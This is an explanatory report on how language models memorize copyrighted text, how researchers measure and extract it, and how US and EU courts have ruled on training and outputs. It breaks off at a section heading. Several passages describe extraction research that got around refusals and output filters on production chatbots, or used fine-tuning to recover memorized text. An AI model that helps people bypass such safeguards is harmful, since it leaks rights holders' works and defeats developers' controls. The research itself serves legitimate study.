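# Copyright lawsuits over memorized text and their effect on how AI models are trained

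## What it means for a model to memorize text, and why copyright law cares

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can store passages of their training text and reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this storage memorization. It has become an issue in copyright litigation over generative AI. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging infringement. Most challenge the training itself, and a growing number challenge what the systems output. The outcomes matter for which texts companies train on, how they run the training and what they stop a chatbot from printing.

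In a simple example from Germany, lawyers for GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers there, asked ChatGPT for the words of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". They used ordinary questions, such as what the lyrics or the chorus were, or asked for the first verse. ChatGPT did not search the web, and some of the chats used custom versions that the lawyers had set up as "experts" in song lyrics, with search switched off. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), ChatGPT altered the lyrics in places, but they were clearly recognizable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did not dispute that the songs were in its training data. The Munich court found infringement, and the case is now on appeal.

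### How training puts text into a model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a neural network influences the next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay for lawyers that the Munich judges cite, describes a model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales gives "time" a high probability. A separate sampling step then picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. Sampling usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

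The weights get their values mainly in pretraining. The training program runs through an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. In a shorter phase called fine-tuning, developers then train the model on selected prompts with ideal answers and on human ratings of its responses, which turns a text predictor into something that answers questions.

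Each pass over a sentence during training adjusts the model's weights to make that exact wording more likely, though no step stores the text as a database would. If the sentence occurs only once among trillions of tokens, adjustments from the other text mostly outweigh its effect, and the model retains grammar, common phrases and facts that many texts share. A famous chorus appears in the same words on many websites, so the adjustments toward it add up. According to the Munich judgment, repetition in the training data is presumably the main cause of memorization, which occurs especially in large models.

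The probability that a model produces a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token compound over the whole passage. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5 will produce a particular run of 50 tokens less than once in a quadrillion attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will produce the run about three times in five.

### In the data, in the weights, in the output

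Arguments about memorization often confuse three facts that the technical terms distinguish: that a text was in the training data, that the weights encode it, and that it appeared in an output. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Memorization in this sense is a property of the weights, whether or not anyone prompts the model. Extraction is deliberately getting the copy out, usually as a test. Regurgitation is when a deployed system outputs the copy, whether or not the user was looking for it.

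A model does not necessarily memorize a text in its training data, since most of what it learns from that data is general. Nor will it necessarily output a text it has memorized. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that some memorized text is hard to extract.

Inferring from a model's output that its weights contain memorized text also requires care. Short matches can occur by coincidence or because a phrase is common, so researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words. The prompt also must not contain the text being tested, because repeating the first sentence of *Harry Potter* from the prompt shows only that a chatbot can follow instructions.

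An output can copy a text that the weights do not contain, because many chatbots now fetch web pages while composing an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. GEMA's lawyers ruled this out by switching the search function off. In *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on those articles, and treated the case as one about retrieval and the chatbot's answers.

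The sharpest dispute is over whether the copy comes from the model or from the prompt. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, the newspaper showed GPT-4 continuing one of its articles on the New York taxi industry for hundreds of words with only scattered differences. OpenAI replied that such prompting was "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's argument by saying that its lead article is also on any toothpick, given exact enough instructions for where to look and how to translate the measurements into text.

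OpenAI gave the Munich court a similar example, a riddle made of thirteen small tasks, which included giving another word for "without breath", writing six times six as a number, and naming a German goalkeeper by surname. Joined together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges accepted that a user can provoke an output in this way, but found that GEMA's few simple questions were very different from the riddle.

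That seems right, and it also answers Cowen. Instructions for reading an article off a toothpick would have to carry about as much information as the article. GEMA's lawyers typed little more than a song title, so nearly all the information in the lyrics must have come from the model. The *Times* example is somewhat less clear, since its prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs of the article, but the continuation was still text that the prompt did not contain. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that a developer may be able to stop such text from reaching users, but they argue that the model had already memorized it during training.

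### What copyright law restricts

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work, so others need permission or a legal exception to copy it. The European Union defines this right very broadly, covering reproduction that is "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent", by any means and in whole or in part.

Each of the three facts can involve a different act of copying. To build a dataset, developers download works and convert them into machine-readable form, usually copying them whole. If the weights encode a text, the model itself may count as another copy. The Munich court ruled that it did in a case about song lyrics, but an English court ruled that it did not in a case about an image generator. Lemley and Cooper note that American courts have not yet addressed the question. An output that repeats the text may be another reproduction, and under EU law it may also infringe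 the separate right to make a work available to the public.

In the United States the main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without a license. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work, with creative writing generally better protected than factual writing;
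3. the amount and importance of the portion used, relative to the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges have no formula for combining the factors. Under the first, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new or serves a different purpose, and developers argue that learning patterns from a novel is very different from selling the novel. Memorization makes that argument harder to make. It also bears on the third and fourth factors, because a system that prints long stretches of a book might replace some sales of it. The fourth factor has already mattered in cases about training. In two of the 2025 rulings that Lemley and Cooper list, judges found training language models to be fair use, though one judge stressed how little evidence of market harm the authors who sued had offered. In a third, the judge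 rejected a legal research company's fair use defense, mainly because the company was building a substitute for the product it had copied.

EU copyright law relies on specific exceptions rather than a general fair use defense. The most relevant one here is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which covers text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the directive's definition of mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analyzing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 allows copying of lawfully accessible works for that purpose, including by commercial companies. A rights holder can opt out by expressly reserving the right, in machine-readable form if the work is online, and a developer then needs a license.

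An opt-out system requires the author to act. Under the alternative, an opt-in system, developers would need a license for every item. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta helped fund, prefers the opt-out but concedes that it works only with standardized, machine-readable reservations. Those do not exist yet. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open licenses of that name, complains that there is no agreed standard and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, a file websites use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone.

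The scope of Article 4 is also unsettled. The Munich court held that it covers copies made to assemble a training dataset, but not copies that remain in the model, because those serve no further analysis. In his opinion of November 2026, Szpunar considers that the exception normally permits the use of protected works to train language models, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press summary in Spanish. He also advised the judges not to rule on training, because the question is hypothetical on the facts of the case. His opinion does not bind them, and they have not yet given judgment.

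### Wording, facts and lost sales

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas expressed. A chatbot that prints a song's chorus has copied expression, while one that explains what the song is about generally has not, although a paraphrase can still infringe if it follows the original closely enough. Szpunar draws a similar line for news, under which an answer can report the facts in an article but may infringe if it reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original.

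His test combines recognizable copying with market substitution, the replacement of the original by the copy, but either can occur without the other. Fifty memorized tokens from a long novel are good evidence about the model's weights, yet nobody would read them instead of buying the book. A summary of a news story may copy no sentence and still deprive the publisher of a visit, which is part of what press publishers fear from chatbots. Cooper therefore warns against treating evidence of extraction as evidence of lost sales. The two are much more closely linked for song lyrics, because the whole work is short enough to fit in one answer.

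### Where developers can intervene

Developers have four broad kinds of control over memorized text.

| Control | What the developer does | Where it acts | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Leaves works out, licenses them, honors opt-outs, or removes repeated copies (deduplication) | Training data | Models already trained |
| Training method | Changes the training procedure so that exact wording leaves a weaker trace | Weights, during training | The copies in the dataset |
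| Output filter | Runs separate software that checks a response and blocks or alters it | Output | The dataset and the weights |
| Unlearning | Changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had not trained on certain data | Weights, after training | The copying that took place earlier |

A filter can reduce the risk of a claim over a model's outputs, but it doesn't address a claim that the model is itself a copy. No control applied after the dataset exists can change how a company obtained its books. Filters would matter especially under Szpunar's proposal, which would hold a chatbot provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

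Refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model to decline requests for protected text, does not fit neatly into the table because it changes the weights but may leave the memorized passages in them. Cooper describes an experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. External filters work only while the developer runs the system, so a company that publishes a model's weights for download cannot make users keep the filter.

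Developers had reasons besides the lawsuits to want these controls. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that almost all the early research on memorization in generative models concerned privacy, and a developer might remove duplicates to avoid wasting computation. Litigation may have caused companies to adopt the controls, or it may mostly have added a reason for things they were doing anyway.

The other question is whether the controls help with safety, for example by keeping instructions for making a biological weapon out of a model's answers. They may not, because copyright concerns wording, and a dangerous instruction is still dangerous when paraphrased. A filter that looks for long verbatim matches would miss the paraphrase. Data selection and unlearning might do better, since a developer can in principle aim them at a whole subject, but it is unclear whether the versions built for copyright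 remove the knowledge or only the sentences.

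## How much models memorize and how researchers measure it

Most language models have memorized little of most books they trained on, but a few have memorized particular books almost completely. Both findings come from the same experiments, so each side in a lawsuit can accurately quote the research in its favor. The measured amount of memorization depends heavily on what researchers count as a match and how hard they try to extract one.

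### The 50-token test

The standard test uses a passage of 100 tokens from the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. They usually switch off random sampling, so the model always takes its most probable next token and each passage gets a yes or no. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure in research and in the reports companies publish with new models.

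The target has to be fairly long because a good model can guess short pieces of text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that were in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. With a target of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the older passages exactly. The false-positive rate estimated from the newer passages was 1.8%, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token targets, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out not to be new text.

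Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens because of this kind of guessing. The exact number is a convention, and length alone does not make a test valid. One published method counts a text as memorized if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. The search finds such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line about the shots you don't take. Using Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after that model was trained. They propose running every test on comparable unseen text as well, and counting a passage as memorized only if the model assigns it a higher probability than it assigns to such text.

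Much of this work goes back to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training text from a language model in 2021. In a follow-up paper, they found that extraction increases with model size, prompt length and the number of copies of a text in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of books so far, reports broadly consistent results. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and could extract about 12.5% of the novel with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a text is absent from the weights.

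Model size predicts memorization less reliably for any single book. At a strict setting, the much smaller Pythia 12B reproduced slightly more of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did, though both figures were well under 1%.

### From yes or no to a probability

A yes-or-no test discards information, because with random sampling switched on, a model that fails it might still produce the target once in every five attempts. Probabilistic extraction, a method that Jamie Hayes and colleagues introduced, measures that chance, *p*, directly by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens:

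p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every correct token has a probability of 0.98, *p* is about 0.36. If each has a probability of 0.90, *p* is only about 0.005. The chance of seeing the target at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two attempts give a 60% chance of extracting the first passage, but it takes about 135 attempts to have an even chance of extracting the second. A user who asks once would often see the first passage and almost never the second, even though the model assigns a very high probability to every word of both.

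Researchers who have the weights can avoid all those attempts by running the model once over the full passage and reading off the probability it assigned to each correct token. Interfaces to production models generally don't reveal these probabilities, which is one reason the most detailed measurements are of open-weight models.

In the book study, Cooper and colleagues set a cutoff for *p*, counting a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%. That is one success in a thousand attempts, or an average probability of about 87% per token. To check whether a model could reach that cutoff by guessing, they tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after those models had finished training. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, everything except the copyright notice and some popular quotations fell short of the cutoff by a factor of more than a trillion.

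So the cutoff is much stricter than proving memorization requires. The 2026 paper *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replaces it with a comparison between two books by the same author, one from the training data and one published too late to be in it. A passage in the older book counts as memorized if the model assigns it a higher probability than every original passage in the newer one. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a user with the right prompts could expect to extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least probable of the novel's memorized passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

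Both percentages are correct. The larger one is more relevant to a claim that the model contains a copy, and the smaller one to a claim about what users can get it to output.

### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 study covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models. All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 books at random. The other 100, which they chose deliberately, included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

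For each book, the researchers ran the probabilistic test on a 100-token passage, moved forward ten characters and ran it again, continuing to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* alone has about 27,000 of these overlapping passages. The researchers then calculated coverage, the share of each book's characters that fall inside at least one extractable target.

Most models had memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the outlier, but even its average extraction rate on a random sample of Books3 passages was only about 0.6%. Yet its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3%, and it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of *Harry Potter* was still 43% when counting only passages that it would produce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, whose author is a named plaintiff in the case against Meta, coverage was below 0.4%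 in every model at every reported cutoff.

Defendants have cited low average rates of memorization to describe it as a rare bug. That is a fair description of the training set as a whole, but it would be a weak defense if J. K. Rowling sued, because copyright infringement is judged work by work. For the same reason, an author can't use the memorization of *Harry Potter* as evidence that the model has memorized a less famous novel.

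Models trained on the same book can memorize very different amounts of it. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and about 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Comparisons within the Llama family are cleaner because Meta trained all of the versions tested on Books3. Newer versions generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. With a cutoff of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 25% for Llama 1 65B and 91% for Llama 3.1 70B. Something in how Meta trained the later models must have caused the increase, but the experiments do not identify what.

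Cooper and colleagues generally agree that nobody would pirate a book by extracting it in 50-token pieces, since you would need to own about half of it already to write the prompts. But they also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter* from a single prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is the start of the book's first line. They used a search method that looks for the most probable continuation, then used each new stretch of text as the prompt for the next. The result had a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case, and the method would not reproduce most of the books they tested.

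### Books in production models

Those experiments used models without chatbot fine-tuning or output filters. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether extraction would still work on commercial systems that have both. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 with thirteen books, eleven of them still under copyright in the United States.

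In the first phase of the experiment, the researchers gave the model the book's opening, typically the first sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. If the answer was close enough to the book's text, they moved to the second phase and kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request as written, but the researchers had to get around safeguards before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would comply.

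Because the outputs ran to many thousands of words with small errors, an exact-match test would have been useless. The researchers instead calculated "near-verbatim recall". Their software looks for matching runs of words in the same order as in the book, joins runs separated by a few words, and discards any resulting passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

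| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

This book was among the most successful cases. Recall was 10% or less in most of the experiments, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost in full, two of them in copyright. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in any model's training data, and all four models failed at the opening request.

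The table can't be used to rank the models because the researchers chose different settings for each one, partly to avoid triggering output filters, and each figure comes from one run. GPT-4.1's low score also reflects refusals more than memorization. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

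The figures also describe these systems as they were in the late summer of 2025. By the end of that November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. In December, after the 90-day notice period they had given the companies, the researchers found that their procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models might reproduce more or less memorized text, because training data and safeguards can change from one release to the next.

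### The "Alignment Whack-a-Mole" dispute

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The researchers trained the models to expand plot summaries into full prose, using one author's books as examples. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books and collected 100 responses to each summary.

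Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors, and the longest unbroken runs exceeded 460 words. Those authors' books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have memorized the long passages in earlier training.

The 85–90% figure is a much looser measure. The researchers' software compared each response with the entire book and marked every run of five or more matching words as covered. It then calculated what share of the book was covered by the matches from all the responses combined.

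In September 2026, Cooper, a co-author of the 2025 book study and of the tests on production models, published a detailed objection. He argues that five words are far too few to show memorization, because a capable model will write a phrase such as "two cups on the table" without having memorized it. The models also generated 100 responses per passage, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which gave such coincidences many chances to occur.

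Cooper's other main complaint is that the prompts may have given the model some of the words it was being tested on. Each summary was about half as long as the passage and followed the same order of events. In his invented example, a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model could easily turn this into "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the software would count the sentence as memorized if it appeared in the book. The researchers did remove five-word sequences that also appeared in the prompt, but that step misses words the model has rearranged.

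Cooper also pointed to one of the paper's own experiments, in which GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after the researchers fine-tuned it on machine-written stories. They described this result as "near-zero extraction". Cooper argues that the same score can't mean nearly nothing in a control experiment and a fifth of a book in the main results, but he accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction.

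Liu and colleagues address some of this in a version of the paper that includes analyses Cooper had said were missing. In the experiments with models fine-tuned on Murakami, coverage averaged 48.5%. Matches of only five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered text, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. Multiplying the average coverage by the average share from long runs puts those runs at roughly 3% of a typical book. The added detail therefore mostly supports Cooper on the headline number.

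Again, some books were far above the average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and about 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Runs that long would easily pass the usual length test. As in the open-weight results, a few very popular books were memorized heavily and most others much less. Across the 81 books, the share reproduced rose with the number of ratings on the book website Goodreads.

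The same version estimates how much coverage coincidence can produce. The researchers compared books with responses to summaries of unrelated books, and coverage averaged 11.1%. That is well below the main results, so common phrases cannot explain most of the coverage in those results. This comparison doesn't address the complaint about leakage, because a summary of one book will not contain the names and events of another.

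The researchers also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its passage and the length of the longest match. This is good evidence that leakage did not produce the long matches, but little evidence either way about the five-word ones. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would test for both problems.

Even if the 90% figure were valid, the extracted text would not have been a readable book. The fragments come out of order and mixed with other text. Sorting them and writing the summaries both require a copy of the original. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500.

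### How often ordinary users see memorized text

All of these researchers were trying to extract memorized text, but most users are not. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from the news publishers' lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI's expert examined a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarizes a brief OpenAI filed in October. As of November, the judge had not decided whether fair use applied, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

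That is about one instance per 830,000 conversations. This estimate rests on only 24 instances, so if the sample was random and the instances were independent, the true rate is probably between one in 560,000 and one in 1.3 million. OpenAI also says the publishers' own experts found "similarly tiny rates", in the summary's words. This is OpenAI's account of its opponents' evidence, and the summary gives no numbers for it.

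If the sample is representative, regurgitation is very rare in everyday use of ChatGPT. That matters for any argument that readers use the chatbot to get whole articles for free. At ChatGPT's scale, though, even this rate can produce a fair number of copies, about 1,200 per billion conversations.

The sample cannot show how much text the weights contain, because refusals and filters may stop memorized text before a user sees it, and most people never ask for any. Nearly all of the 20 million conversations were presumably about something other than a newspaper article, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a request for protected text succeeds. GEMA's lawyers got song lyrics by asking only simple questions. The share of requests for protected text that succeed would be more informative. The count also depends on which texts the expert searched for and how long a match had to be, and it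 leaves out close paraphrases.

The conversation logs are also in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accuse the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If the deleted conversations contained more copied text than the surviving ones, which the accusation alone does not establish, the sample would understate the rate of copying.

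## How United States courts have treated memorized text

The main American rulings on AI training come from cases in which users saw little or none of the copied text. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco found that training language models on books was fair use, and in both cases the lack of copied output helped the developer. In September 2026, one appeals court rejected fair use for a legal search tool whose users never saw the copied material. Another dismissed programmers' claim about near-verbatim code generated by Copilot, because the law they relied on covers removing copyright notices from a work, and the generated code never had any. Two pending cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, raise the issue of copied chatbot output much more directly.

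### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, over nine of their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept all the files in a central library and drew on them to train its models. The company asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on facts the parties don't dispute. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled on the request in *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

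The authors argued that each trained model contained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed that this was true and that a model could have recited the books almost word for word if asked. This assumption was generous to the authors, since most models memorize little of most books. But he still held that any copies inside the model that training reasonably required were part of a transformative use. He compared the model to a person who memorizes the modern classics and then writes in a blend of their styles, which copyright law allows.

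The outputs mattered much more to Alsup. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and he wrote that they "would have a different case" if users had seen infringing outputs. He noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between its users and the model, and compared this to Google Books, which limits search results to short snippets so that people can't use it to read whole books. The lack of copied output helped Anthropic on three of the four fair use factors. It supported Alsup's finding that training was transformative. It made copying entire books "especially reasonable", because the third factor mainly concerns how much of the text becomes available to the public. It also meant that Claude was not supplying substitutes for the books.

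The authors did not contest the effectiveness of the filters, so nobody had tested them in court. Alsup's finding rested on that choice and is not a measurement of how well the filters worked. The tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book began less than two months later.

Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use and found that all four fair use factors weighed against Anthropic. The company had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, and buying copies later did not excuse the original piracy. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use because each digital file replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed. The parties later settled.

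The order gives developers good reason to buy the books they train on and to filter outputs, but much less reason to reduce memorization itself, because Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training while assuming that the models had memorized the books. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *From Books to Bots* (2025), advises developers to install robust output filtering and monitoring, arguing that the absence of infringing outputs was central to the fair use finding.

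### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors. Meta had downloaded their books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated copies, and used them to train its Llama models. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria had already dismissed two of the authors' claims. He rejected as nonsensical the claim that the models themselves were infringing adaptations of the books. He also dismissed the claim that every output infringed, because the authors had not pointed to any particular output that did.

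By summary judgment, the authors had only very short outputs to show. MBHB's *Copywrong*, a law firm's analysis, reports that Llama produced no more than 50 words from the books, even when prompted in ways designed to extract them. After the main training phase, Meta had also trained its models not to reproduce more than a certain amount of text, according to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair use decisions. In the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate "enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter".

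The finding fits the very low extraction figures for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but a court might not reach the same finding in a suit by an author whose books Llama has memorized heavily. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only the thirteen plaintiffs and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general.

Chhabria found the training highly transformative, as Alsup had, but the two judges disagreed sharply about its effect on the market. Chhabria thought that a model could flood the market with new books that compete with the originals without copying their wording, which he called market dilution. He expected this to have little effect on Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson, but a real one on lesser-known Johnson biographies. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria replied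 that teaching schoolchildren is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. In his view, dilution would often make unlicensed training illegal, but the plaintiffs in this case had barely raised the argument and offered no evidence for it.

Anyone can download Llama's weights, so Meta could not have relied on an external filter as Anthropic did. It won because the model produced so little of these books. After *Kadrey*, a company that publishes weights has a reason to limit what people can extract from the model itself. If a later plaintiff proves market dilution, though, neither a filter nor lower memorization would help the defense much, because the harm would come from text that copies nothing.

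### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions, which are not under copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the system, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. A "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

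The trial judge in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026). The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

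Ross lost even though its product never showed users a headnote. The company raised this point in its appeal, and its questions, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, describe the tool as having "only non-infringing outputs". Keeping copied text out of the outputs is therefore not always enough to avoid liability. A company that wants to compete with the source of its training material needs a license or has to write its own material.

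The reach of the decision is already in dispute. The court described the case as an ordinary copyright dispute and noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court made that distinction deliberately, but that copyright lawyers expect parties in the generative AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. Alsup had distinguished the trial court's decision on the same ground. A rights holders' group takes the broader view in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance calls the decision a "disservice to fair use" in the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

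The ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Elsewhere its influence will probably depend on how closely a product resembles its source. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news is much closer to Ross's position than a general model whose training data included a novel.

### Doe v. GitHub

This case had the most explicit allegations of copied output. Programmers who had published code on GitHub, a code-hosting service that Microsoft owns, said that the coding assistants Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduced it "essentially verbatim" without the author's name or the license. Much open-source code is free to reuse only if the copy includes both.

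The programmers' appeal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it unlawful to "remove or alter" copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, under certain conditions. The appeal was not about copyright infringement, and fair use played no part in the decision. Miller (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury, which was enough to let them sue. But the court ruled against them because, in its view, Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than copying someone's program and removing the notice.

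The distinction is a little awkward technically. The statute concerns removal, but if a model has memorized a function along with the license text above it and outputs only the function, a programmer could reasonably say that the notice has gone missing. The decision does not affect ordinary infringement claims over the same output. Developers in the Ninth Circuit face little risk under section 1202(b) when a model generates text without the original notice, so they have less legal reason to build systems that attach the right attribution.

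The programmers also argued that the companies removed the notices while preparing the training data, but the court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it. The argument may matter more in other cases, since the news publishers suing OpenAI make a version of it. In *Kadrey*, the Northern District of California rejected a similar claim that Meta had stripped notices from books to hide its training on them. The court reasoned that the training was fair use, so there was no infringement to hide.

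### The publishers' case against OpenAI

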